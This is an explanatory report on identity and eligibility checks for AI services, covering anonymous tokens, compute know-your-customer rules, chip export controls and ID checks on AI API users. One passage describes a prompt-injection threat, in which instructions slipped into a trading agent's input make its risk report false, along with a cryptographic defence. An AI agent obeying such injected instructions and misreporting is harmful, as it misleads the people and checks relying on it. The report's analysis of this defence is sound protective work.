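Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests from Apple devices on Apple's servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says that nobody but the user should be able to see the user's data, not even Apple staff, and that the servers must not keep it after responding. Apple still needs to know that a request comes from an eligible device.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the device gets its credentials. The device first identifies itself to Apple's identity service and receives a *token granting token*, which it exchanges with a second service for a batch of one-time tokens. The server that processes the request also checks the token granting token. IronCore Labs, a security company, reports that Apple uses blind RSA signatures for this and that requests contain no user identifier.

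Blind signatures don't hide the device's network address, so Apple routes requests through an outside relay that sees the address but can't read the encrypted request. AI Engineer (2025), summarising a talk by a speaker named Mortensen, identifies the relay as Cloudflare.

| | Privacy Pass | Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks eligibility | Attester | Apple's identity service |
| Who issues the tokens | Issuer | Apple's token granting service |
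| Who accepts them | Origin | Apple |
| Who relays requests | Nobody, unless the user or the service adds a relay | An outside company |
| What collusion can reveal | Attester, issuer and origin can compare times, network addresses and keys | Apple and the relay can match a request to a network address |

If a device reuses its token granting token, a server that secretly kept copies of it could also link the device's requests to each other. Users rely on Apple's server software to prevent this.

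The tokens also don't control which program on the device makes a request. Dittmar and colleagues opened Apple's non-public interfaces on their own devices and benchmarked the model with custom queries, a use Apple hadn't intended. A model provider that issued similar tokens couldn't assume that only its own app would use them.

### Proving "approved for restricted biology work"

A basic token shows the provider only that an issuer approved its holder for something. An *anonymous credential* can contain several attributes, such as name, employer, expiry date and "approved for restricted biology work". According to *EL PASSO* (2020), the user can choose which attributes to disclose, or disclose only a function of them. A researcher could show that she has an unexpired biology approval while hiding her name, employer and the exact expiry date.

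Showing a *single-use* credential twice links the two occasions, while a *multi-use* credential can be shown any number of times without anyone being able to link them. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) explains that multi-use credentials are harder to revoke because the provider can't simply look up a serial number. If the researcher loses her approval, the issuer has to rely on a short expiry date or a more complicated proof that her credential isn't on a revocation list.

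Gopalakrishna notes that the 2024 EU regulation on the European Digital Identity Wallet directs member states to integrate privacy-preserving technologies, including zero-knowledge proofs. With such a proof, a shop could confirm that a customer is over 18 without learning her date of birth.

Gopalakrishna uses the same kind of proof for data that AI agents exchange. In the main example, a trading agent has an order for $7.35 million, and a risk agent must check that the order doesn't exceed the client's $10 million limit. The trading agent's own report isn't enough, because an attacker who had slipped instructions into its input could make that report false.

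The trading agent instead commits to the amount v by publishing C = vG + rH, where G and H are public values and r is a random number that hides v. The checker can subtract C from the limit times G to get a commitment to the remaining allowance without learning v. The agent then proves that both the amount and the allowance lie between 0 and 2³² (in cents). Here the allowance is $2.65 million, so the agent can prove this. For an order of $12.5 million, the allowance would be negative, and the agent couldn't prove that it is in range.

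The gateway that checks the proof is trusted, unlike the reseller's. The company's governance team signs the rules so that a compromised agent can't raise its own limit.

The remaining problem is that the agent could commit to a false amount. Gopalakrishna therefore puts the program that creates the proof in a TEE and ties the proof to the TEE's attestation:

1. The gateway issues a nonce for this order.
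2. The program in the TEE reads the amount and commits to it. It obtains an attestation report containing a hash of the commitment, the rule, the order's reference and the nonce.
3. The program creates the zero-knowledge proof, using the hash of the attestation report as one of the inputs.
4. The gateway checks the report and the proof against the same nonce.

If the report and the proof had separate nonces, an attacker could combine a fresh report with an old, still-valid proof, or the other way round.

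The proof for a 32-bit amount was 608 bytes and, on one virtual processor, took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 millisecond to check. A simpler version, written to be easy to audit, needed 28.3 KB and about three quarters of a second for each step. The system behaved correctly in eleven adversarial experiments, which included altered proofs, replays and attempts to register weaker rules.

These timings don't include attestation on real hardware. Gopalakrishna tested attestation with a mock authority whose signing key anyone could derive, and says the mock establishes no security property. A real attestation report would add several kilobytes and take extra time to check. The test showed that the messages fit together and that the gateway rejects mismatched ones.

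Even with real hardware, the proof wouldn't show that the underlying data were true. It covers the amount the program committed to, and the attestation only identifies the program, so an untrusted host that supplies the data can supply a false amount. Gopalakrishna proposes an encrypted connection from the company's records into the TEE. The paper specifies this connection but doesn't test it, and the records themselves could also be wrong.

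A biology approval that the researcher got by bribing the issuer would pass, as a forged passport would. Hiding her name makes the fraud harder to catch, because the provider can't look her up and see that she has never worked in biology.

### Giving tokens away and tracing abuse

A person who lends out an account risks losing it. The researcher could sell her anonymous tokens to a stranger with less risk, because neither the issuer nor the provider could tell from the tokens who had sold them. The provider would also struggle to spot someone who spreads a dangerous project over fifty harmless-looking sessions, because it couldn't see that they came from one user.

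The simplest way to limit resale is to cap the number of tokens each user gets. *Recent Trends on Privacy-Preserving Technologies under Standardization at the IETF* (2023) lists a ceiling on tokens per client as an open problem for Privacy Pass. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes giving each pseudonym at most k tokens per period, with the issuer recording only the pseudonym and the number of refills. With a limit of 20, a user can sell at most 20 tokens per period, but she is also limited to 20 sessions for her own work. The issuer can't set a separate limit for each website because it doesn't know where she uses the tokens.

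A provider can set its own limit with a DAA pseudonym. If it changes its base number daily, it can count each user's visits in a day without linking them to visits on other days. The provider can then link a user's sessions within the same day, which would let it notice fifty suspicious sessions from one user that day.

*Privacy Pass Reverse Flow* (Meunier, 2026) describes how a service can send the client a state update when a token is redeemed. A provider might use this to give another token to well-behaved users but not to abusers. The provider would have to detect the abuse before sending the update, and an abuser with many unspent tokens could continue for a while.

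Another possibility is to bind the credential to a device. If the secret never leaves a chip, the researcher can't copy it for a hundred customers, but she can still lend out the chip, or leave it connected and relay other people's challenges to it. Chaum suggested measuring how fast the chip answers a series of one-bit challenges, to show that it is inside the card presented at, say, the door of a gym. Over the internet, ordinary delays would hide the extra time a relay adds. Device binding also excludes people without suitable hardware and makes everyone depend on the chip's manufacturer.

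Some schemes reveal a user's identity if she breaks a particular rule. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1988) describes digital coins that expose anyone who spends one twice. The small proof above shows how this can work. Suppose a token fixes the opening number at 8, and the user has to answer a challenge to spend the token. The first shop's challenge is 5 and her answer is 5. If she spends the token again and the second shop's challenge is 6, her answer has to be 1, the remainder when 3 + 6 × 7 = 45 is divided by 11.

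Neither answer alone reveals her secret. But raising the challenge by 1 changed the answer from 5 to 1, a difference of −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The shops now know that her secret is 7, and the bank can look up whose it is.

This deters copying without exposing honest users, and shops don't need to check a central list before each sale. But it catches only people who spend a token more than once, so a researcher who spends a token once to get help with a weapon stays anonymous.

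Such schemes can also be hard to build safely. *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (2026) presents an anonymous token whose tracing depends on a nonstandard mathematical assumption. The bank must issue these tokens one at a time, because an attacker who requests many at once can forge extra ones.

For broader kinds of abuse, somebody has to decide when to lift the anonymity. Jakobsson and Yung, in *Revokable and Versatile Electronic Money*, consider criminals who force a bank to sign blinded coins, which the bank can't trace because they look like any others. Their answer involves an *ombudsman*, a separate authority that has to help verify coins in some circumstances. A model provider could similarly let an independent body identify a user after a serious incident. Users would then have to trust that body not to collude with the provider, a kind of trust that blind signatures had made unnecessary.

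### Personhood credentials

Anonymous credentials can also show just that a user is human. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, propose this in *Personhood credentials* (2024) as a response to AI systems that can pass for people online. An issuer would give each person at most one credential, and the person would appear under a different, unlinkable pseudonym at each service. A service could then limit people to one account each, or ban someone without knowing who they were.

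A personhood credential doesn't show who is typing now, so people short of money could rent theirs to someone who runs bots. The limit of one credential per person makes this more expensive but doesn't prevent it. If there are several issuers, a person may also be able to get a credential from each, so a banned user could come back with another one.

The later proposal in *Clear Human Web* treats it as less important whether a human is at the keyboard. A user's software agent may browse on its own, but a person has to vouch for the agent, and the token limit restricts how much it can do. This fits how people now use AI agents, although it doesn't make the person answerable for a particular request.

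Critics of such systems can cite discriminatory treatment and centralisation, both of which the IETF lists as concerns for Privacy Pass. Websites might give worse service to people who lack tokens, such as those without a passport or a recent phone. If most websites accept tokens from only a few issuers, those issuers will effectively decide who can use the web.

Proof that a user is a person is not enough for a model provider, since a malicious biologist could also supply it. *Clear Human Web* lets a website offer a separate route for identified users. A provider of restricted models would probably want one, because it has to recognise suspected customers when they return and may have to identify them to the authorities.

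## Customer identification for cloud compute, 2023 to 2026

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent them from a cloud provider because building a data centre costs too much. Governments may want to know who the renters are so that they have early warning if somebody is training a model that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Identifying renters could also help the US enforce its export controls. The US has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent those chips in another country and use them over the internet.

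In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) point out that US cloud providers had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. They propose know-your-customer (KYC) checks like those banks carry out, and prefer them to a ban on renting to Chinese companies. Nobody can recall a chip after exporting it, but a provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and cut it off at any time.

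### Who checks, and above what amount

Egan and Heim would give the duty to compute providers, mainly the large cloud companies. They also suggest including companies that train models on their own chips, since these companies would otherwise be exempt.

Their threshold applies to the total number of arithmetic operations a customer uses. Providers can calculate this total because they bill by the chip-hour. If the researcher's employer rents 1,000 chips that each perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second, it can use at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds).

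They suggest initially setting the threshold at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. That threshold would have covered only a handful of projects. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. The government would have to revise the threshold regularly, because better algorithms get the same results with fewer operations.

The provider would also set warning levels, such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, the employer would reach these levels after about 58 and 93 days, and the threshold after about 116. If the employer hadn't passed the checks by then, the provider would end its access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to cross the threshold unexpectedly, because customers usually negotiate such large orders with a sales team, and most will be far below the threshold or well above it.

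| Provider's duty | Details |
|---|---|
| Identify the company | Proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number, directors and board members |
| Identify the people behind it | Names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and ID numbers of key staff and beneficial owners |
| Verify the information | Comparison with government registries at home and abroad |
| Ask about the purpose | A general description of the work and, where relevant, details of anyone to whom the customer sublets |
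| Watch for changes | More computing power than the project should need, or signs of training by a customer who planned only to run a finished model |
| Report high-risk customers to the government | Customers on sanctions lists, with strong ties to a country of concern, with unexplained funding or with unusually large orders |
| Keep records | Computing power provided or refused above the threshold |

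A beneficial owner is anyone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it.

Under these duties, the provider verifies who the customer is, but not who is using the account at a given moment or what they intend to do. The provider checks the company's papers when it signs the contract, and after that anyone with the account's keys can use the chips.

A regulator would also struggle to notice a provider that skipped the checks. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Egan and Heim therefore want substantial fines for deliberate violations and suggest rewards for employees who report them.

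### What providers can learn from their own records

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers already have much of the data needed for customer identification. Billing records help identify the customer and show how much compute it used. Basic technical data can help a provider tell whether the customer is training a large model or running a finished one. Egan and Heim point to the type of chip cluster and how its chips are connected, which tend to differ with the purpose. The provider doesn't have to read the customer's code or data to do this.

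Without such access, the provider can't verify which data a customer used for training or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues think customers may one day be able to prove such details with confidential computing, which relies on TEEs. These proofs would be open to the same physical attacks as other TEE evidence.

A customer might also disguise its work, and Heim and colleagues list making the classification hard to evade as an unsolved problem. Identity is uncertain too, because billing records identify who pays, who may not be the person using the compute. If the researcher's employer rents through a reseller, the provider's records contain the reseller's name and the combined usage of all its customers.

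### US rules and bills, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), such as rented servers, to verify the identity of their foreign customers (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The rule would be broader than Egan and Heim's scheme in that it would cover foreign customers who rent one small server, but narrower in that it would not cover American companies that train the largest models. The duty would extend to the providers' foreign resellers (National Law Review, 2024) but not to their foreign subsidiaries (Kelley Drye, *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, 2024).

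According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), the provider first checks whether the customer and its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the provider has nothing more to do. Otherwise it records their names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, IP addresses, and means and source of payment, and verifies this information. Each provider also needs written rules on what to do if it still can't tell who the customer is. It might refuse to open an account, restrict the account during further checks, or close or monitor an existing one.

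The proposal was based partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

By 2026, lawmakers and officials were focusing on remote access to exported chips. On January 12, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs those controls, did not treat cloud services as exports at the time. On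 January 15, a new rule in the Federal Register (2026) required applicants for certain chip export licences to list remote users who were located in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies were. The bill was still before Congress on July 30, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026).

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports. Anyone who knowingly sends advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the US needs a licence if the centre gives certain companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under US arms embargoes.

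The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would exceed it. The limit measures capacity, unlike Egan and Heim's threshold, so 758 chips count the same whether the customer rents them for a day or a year. At full speed, the chips would need about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations.

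The chip seller must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among linked data centres. Anyone already providing such access has 90 days from the effective date to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

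It is unclear whether BIS has the authority to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" its export regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. It now says that a 2023 restriction already covered chips if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. Data centre operators who read the old rule differently may have violated it without knowing.

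Congress may settle the question. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach two bills, neither yet law, to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would limit Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad, and the Chip Security Act deals with tracking exported chips.

### Resellers, foreign data centres and providers as hosts

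The US rules depend heavily on what an intermediary declares about its customers. A signed declaration proves who made it, and a false one may lead to a fine, but a signature doesn't show that the customers exist or know about the rental.

A fresh proof from the user could show this. Suppose the researcher's employer rents 1,000 chips through the reseller, and a separate validation party has already checked the employer's papers and owners:

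1. The validation party sends the employer a nonce n.
2. An authorised employee signs s = Sign(sk, (n, H(r))). Here r is a description of the rental, with the names of the reseller and the provider, the number of chips and the dates.
3. The validation party checks the signature and tells the provider that a company it has identified has just approved this rental.

The reseller can't use the employer's name without the employer's knowledge, or attach the employer's approval to a larger order. If the validation party repeats the request every week, the reseller also can't keep using the name after the employer has left. The benefit would depend on which party is dishonest.

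| Untrusted host | What its declaration proves | What a fresh proof would add | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller that rents in bulk | The reseller named certain customers | Each named customer approved its rental | A customer approves the rental and lets somebody else use the chips |
| Foreign data centre | The data centre gave the chip seller a list of customers | The customers on the list are real | The data centre leaves a customer off the list |
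| Cloud provider | The provider claims to have made its checks | The regulator gets a record that the provider didn't write | The provider skips the process for a favoured customer or its own project |

The omissions in the last two rows are the hardest to detect, because a signature can only confirm names that are on the list. An inspector could look for omissions by comparing the signed rentals with the number of chips. The operator of a data centre with 10,000 chips and signed rentals for 7,000 would have to explain what the other 3,000 are doing. If the operator said they were idle, the inspector would need other evidence, such as the building's power use.

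A validation party that colluded with the data centre could invent customers to account for those 3,000 chips. This is a particular risk if both are in the same country and its government wants to hide a project. When the cloud provider is the suspect, the regulator has to act as the relying party, because the provider can't credibly check itself.

### Chips that need a permit

A dishonest operator can skip a check that happens outside the chip. In *offline licensing*, the chip itself refuses to work without a valid permit. The word "offline" means that it doesn't need an internet connection, since the owner can bring it the permit on a memory stick. One version would work as follows:

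1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number c and the public key of a licensing authority, such as a government office.
2. When the chip's permit is running out, it creates a nonce n. The owner sends c and n to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it returns the permit p = Sign(sk, (c, n, b)). Here sk is the authority's private key, and b is the number of operations the chip may perform.
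4. The chip checks the permit and deletes n, so that nobody can use the same permit twice. It then counts down from b, and at zero it stops or slows down.

A permit could have an expiry date instead, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner can't set back. The smart cards of 1990 had the same problem because they had no clock.

The permit identifies the chip and, through the authority's records, the owner who applied, but not the customer using the chip. If the owner is a data centre in Malaysia, the chip will run training jobs for a Chinese developer or a local hospital under the same permit.

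Adding the user to the scheme would take two changes. First, the authority would issue a permit only after the user had signed c, n and b and a validation party had confirmed the user's identity. Second, the permit would contain the user's public key, and the chip would run only programs signed with the matching private key. Without the second change, the owner could get a permit with one customer's help and use it for another's work. The scheme would suit long rentals best, because the chip would need a new permit for every new customer. A customer could still sign somebody else's program.

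All of this assumes that the owner can't reset the counter or replace the authority's key inside the chip, so Baker and colleagues' doubts about the security of AI chips apply here too. Buyers may also object to giving an office in another country the power to switch off their data centre. Anyone who stole that office's private key could license any chip.

### Locating a chip by timing its answers

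Another proposal is to check where a chip is. A trusted server at a known location, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer. The chip signs the nonce with a private key from its manufacturer. When the answer arrives, the landmark checks the signature and stops the timer.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets the chip's answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,500 km each way, so the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so the true limit is usually closer to 1,000 km.

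Relaying the challenge doesn't help a smuggler, because the added delay makes the chip seem farther away. A slow network can make a chip fail even when it is where its owner says it is, so the landmark has to repeat the test several times. Checking location this way is still easier than using timing to detect a relay between two servers, because the servers may be in neighbouring buildings. The method fails if the owner extracts the chip's key and puts it in a small computer in Singapore, or if the landmark's operator colludes with the owner.

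Eastland reports that NVIDIA and other companies had previously called tracking the location of AI chips untested and possibly infeasible. In 2026, however, NVIDIA announced that it would require its non-US "neocloud" customers, which specialise in renting out AI chips, to use software that can track the location of their processors for government audits. The announcement suggests that some form of tracking is practical, but it doesn't show that tracking would withstand an owner who tampers with the chip or its software.

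Even a perfect location check can't stop remote access. A Chinese company that rents chips in Singapore doesn't need to move them, so the chips will pass every check. For the check to cover the user too, the chip would have to sign the landmark's nonce together with the public key of the customer whose program it is running. A trusted part of the chip would need to enforce this, as with the extended permit. Timing responses from the customer's security key would add little, because the US rule depends on who owns and controls the company, and its staff could be anywhere.

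### Costs, privacy and ways around the checks

The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that it had "grave concerns" about the proposal to identify cloud customers. It expected the proposal to harm a wide range of companies and users who value the privacy of personal and commercial information.

Verifying customers could be expensive, judging by banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. A small hosting company might have to verify thousands of foreign customers who each pay a few dollars a month. Egan and Heim propose a light check for ordinary customers and a thorough one only for those near the threshold. This seems a good answer for their scheme, because a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on computing can afford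 to document its owners. However, it would miss dangerous models that need little computing power, and Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons.

Egan and Heim respond to concerns about surveillance by arguing that providers can measure usage without reading a customer's code or data. Their scheme would still have providers store directors' home addresses and ID numbers. An anonymous credential could reduce the personal data providers hold, because the validation party would keep the documents and the provider would learn only that nobody in a listed country owns the customer.

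Customer identification becomes difficult when providers need to recognise that they share a customer. Banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and people responded by splitting larger sums into several smaller ones, a practice called *structuring*. A developer could similarly rent 40% of the threshold amount from each of three providers without reaching a warning level at any of them. Splitting a single training run this way is less attractive because developers prefer one large group of closely connected chips, but they could also run separate parts of a project at different providers.

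Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare their customers, though US antitrust law may restrict this. They mention *private set intersection*, which finds the names that appear on two lists without revealing the others. One version uses the same kind of blinding as Privacy Pass tokens:

1. Provider A converts each customer's tax number into a value T, multiplies it by a secret number a and sends the result, [a]T, to provider B.
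2. B multiplies this by its own secret number b and returns [ab]T. It also sends the values for its own customers, [b]U.
3. A multiplies those by a to get [ab]U. If one of them equals one of the [ab]T values, the two providers have a customer in common.

This works only if the customer gives both providers the same tax number, and a developer with three shell companies has three.

A *shell company* exists mainly on paper, often to hide who is behind it. It can have genuine registration papers, a real director and its own signing key, so it can pass every check and answer every fresh challenge. Its backers can also split the ownership so that nobody reaches the 25% limit, for example by giving five people 20% each. The provider then has to judge who has "substantial control". Egan and Heim expected malicious actors to keep hiding their identities, but thought government investigators could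 carry out spot checks because few customers need so much computing power.

Even when a customer is not a shell company, a supplier may not know who will use the chips or computing power it sells. The Singapore data centre company Megaspeed was a major NVIDIA customer and faced allegations that it had helped provide restricted chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. NVIDIA knew who its customer was, but the allegations concerned where the chips or their computing power went next. The November rule covers some such cases, including a customer outside China that trains a model for a Chinese company, but the data centre still has to find out whom its customer is working for.

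Customers can also leave for providers with looser rules. Egan and Heim accept that US rules alone could eventually drive business abroad, but note that US companies own most of the world's large data centres. They suggest an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. As a last resort, the US could withhold chips from countries that didn't cooperate.

The November rule uses the supply of chips in this way, but it applies only abroad. National Law Review points out that chips installed in the US have not been exported, so the rule's text doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents them there. The 2024 proposal would have required the cloud provider to identify that customer.

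Customers may also switch to another kind of service. The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act covers only rented infrastructure, so it would miss a developer that trains its model on a managed platform, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS. The House version could extend to software sold as a service, including finished AI models, which a customer can use without renting chips.

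## Identity checks on API users and the resale of access, 2023 to 2026

A customer who only wants to use a finished model doesn't have to rent chips. She opens an account with the model provider, and her software sends requests through the provider's *API* (application programming interface), a connection made for programs. The provider recognises the software by its *API key*:

1. The researcher logs in to the provider's website and asks for a key. The provider generates a long random string and notes which account it belongs to.
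2. She copies the key into her software's settings.
3. The software sends the key with every request. The provider looks up the account, checks which models it may use and adds the request to its bill.

An API key is a *bearer* credential: anyone who holds it can use it. Like a password, it offers no protection against replay, but keys tend to spread further than passwords. A programmer may put the same key on a laptop, on two servers and in a program that colleagues share. Developers accept the risk because software can use the key without anyone present, so the researcher's program can run all night.

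The provider uses the API key to identify which account to charge. If the account belongs to a company with 200 programmers, any of them could have sent the request. If it belongs to a reseller, the sender could be any of the reseller's customers.

### Passports, selfies and company papers

OpenAI began verifying the identity of organisations in April 2025 and opened more advanced models to those that passed, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Anthropic began verifying some Claude users a year later. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* and OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describe the companies' current rules.

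| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What a person shows | A physical government photo ID and possibly a live selfie | The same |
| What an organisation shows | Its legal name, address and registration number, plus the ID of the person applying | Its legal name, address and planned use of OpenAI. OpenAI may also ask for a tax number, official documents and proof that the applicant may act for the organisation. |
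| When | On access to "certain capabilities", during routine checks, or for safety and legal reasons | Before the use of certain products, features, models or programmes |
| Who checks | Persona, a company that verifies identities for other businesses | Persona has done the ID check. The review of an organisation may include business and tax records. |
| Who keeps the images | Persona. Anthropic sets the rules and can view the records on Persona's platform. | OpenAI doesn't say on its help page |
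| After a failed check | More attempts, then a request for help | The customer keeps the access it already had |

(Persona's role at OpenAI comes from *Callback from Persona ID check does not reach OpenAI*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.)

OpenAI's check covers API customers directly. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, but the check doesn't limit how many people then use the organisation's API keys.

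It is less clear which businesses Anthropic checks. It changed its privacy policy on July 8, 2026 to cover images of ID documents, photos or videos of users, and templates of their facial geometry. Anthropic says the changes apply only to its consumer plans, so they don't cover its Developer Platform, where API customers get their keys. Anthropic first described the ID check only for individuals. It later added the version for organisations but didn't specify which organisations have to pass it.

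A spokesperson said the policy change affected only a small subset of users, whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal (SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026)). The help page would allow much wider use of ID checks, because Anthropic doesn't name the "certain capabilities" that can trigger one.

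Neither company accepts digital IDs, so a customer has to show the whole document and can't use a digital wallet to prove one fact about herself without revealing the rest.

### OpenAI's cyber programme

OpenAI has stricter rules for Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security researchers, which it now also calls Daybreak Access. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI launched the programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added levels for people willing to provide more evidence of their work. There are now two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Customers need Daybreak Red for fewer refusals from the flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, or for specialised cyber models.

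An individual applicant goes through these steps:

1. She takes out a paid plan and turns on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways to log in.
2. She registers at least one physical security key. OpenAI checks the manufacturer's attestation to confirm the model, and doesn't count a passkey stored on a phone or computer.
3. She passes the identity check, which includes her government ID.

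Existing members had until October 1, 2026 to meet the security requirements. A member who later removes her only qualifying key can lose approval, in which case she has to repeat the identity check.

This gives OpenAI a fairly strong link between a passport and a login, but the link depends on the first check. OpenAI has already corrected a technical problem in that process. It removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply.

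Organisations follow a different process, in which the person who submits the application has her ID checked and provides information about the business. The contract terms, which appear in English on OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of the application page, define three kinds of approved credential: the organisation's ID, its API keys and the IDs of particular users. The organisation may give access only to staff who need it, and may not share or sell that access without OpenAI's written consent. It is responsible for everything anyone does with the credentials.

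An owner of the organisation's account turns on API access to the programme for a particular project. The project's API key then unlocks the approved models, provided the software also selects the right setting in each request. Users don't need a security key, so a colleague who copies the API key from a shared folder can get the same answers as the engineer who was supposed to have it.

For GPT-6 Cyber, one of the specialised models, OpenAI also requires the organisation's network address to be on an approved list. This should stop a thief who uses a stolen API key from an address that isn't on the list, but not one who has broken into the organisation's server.

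OpenAI therefore has better evidence about an individual researcher logging in to her account than about an engineer at an approved company whose software sends thousands of requests. To compensate, it relies partly on its contract with the company. The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply to the programme, so the company has good reason to watch its staff.

### Objections to document and face checks

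Much of the criticism of Anthropic's check is about Persona. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* cites an AI-written summary of a Reddit thread in which users overwhelmingly opposed the new privacy policy. This is weak evidence of what most customers think, because people who don't mind a policy rarely post about it, but some of the objections are specific.

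Founders Fund, the investment firm Peter Thiel co-founded, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the chat service Discord chose Persona for age checks, then reversed the decision after its users protested, according to El Observador's *Anthropic podrá pedirte el pasaporte o una selfie para usar Claude*. During that dispute, Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, said that Thiel was not on the board, did not advise the company and had no role in its operations.

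Critics also want to know how long Persona keeps the images. Anthropic sets the period but did not disclose it when it introduced the check, as ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted, or when it changed the policy in the summer. El Observador contrasts this with the games company Roblox, another Persona customer, which says that images are deleted immediately after processing. The period matters because a user whose images leak can't change her face as she could a password.

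The US government can also demand records from Persona. Anthropic promises not to share identity data except with its fraud prevention partners or in response to valid legal demands, so its promise doesn't answer this objection.

Anthropic gives firmer assurances on other points. It says it doesn't train models on the data, asks for the minimum it needs, and limits its partners by contract to verification and fraud prevention. It also says it uses the data only to confirm who a user is. However, the same page mentions "legal and safety obligations", and SC Media reports that the purposes include enforcing the terms of service and investigating fraud. These uses are sensible for a safety check, but they go beyond confirming identity.

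The design also lets Anthropic link a user's passport to her prompts, which blind signatures would prevent. Anthropic can look up the passport behind an account when it needs to, such as to review an appeal. This helps it investigate misuse, but the user has to trust it not to look without a good reason.

Both model companies use Persona, so a break-in there could expose customers of both, and a dishonest Persona employee might be able to approve a false identity for either.

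Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that some users will switch to companies that don't ask for ID, or run models on their own computers. Forrester expects the checks to reduce attacks and make users easier to track, but sees no need for them on simple questions, such as one about a sports team's strategy. This is an argument for asking for ID only where a model could do serious harm, as OpenAI does in its cyber programme.

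### The resale market

Customers go to resellers for lower prices, easier payment or models that the provider doesn't offer in their country. The published figures cover only parts of this market.

The largest part of API resale with a public count is legitimate. OpenRouter, which gives customers one account for many companies' models, reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens a month. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and an independent estimate that OpenRouter's traffic, at an earlier level, was about 2% of the world's total.

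The provider often can't tell a reseller's customers apart. Sun and colleagues examined five open-source programs for running a resale service and connected them to OpenAI and Anthropic. By default, none gave each customer a separate credential with the provider.

A large reseller would have trouble doing so even if it wanted to. Anthropic lets an organisation divide its account into at most 100 workspaces, and OpenAI doesn't sell additional organisations through self-service. Some resellers let customers supply their own keys from the provider, which solves the problem for those who already have an account there.

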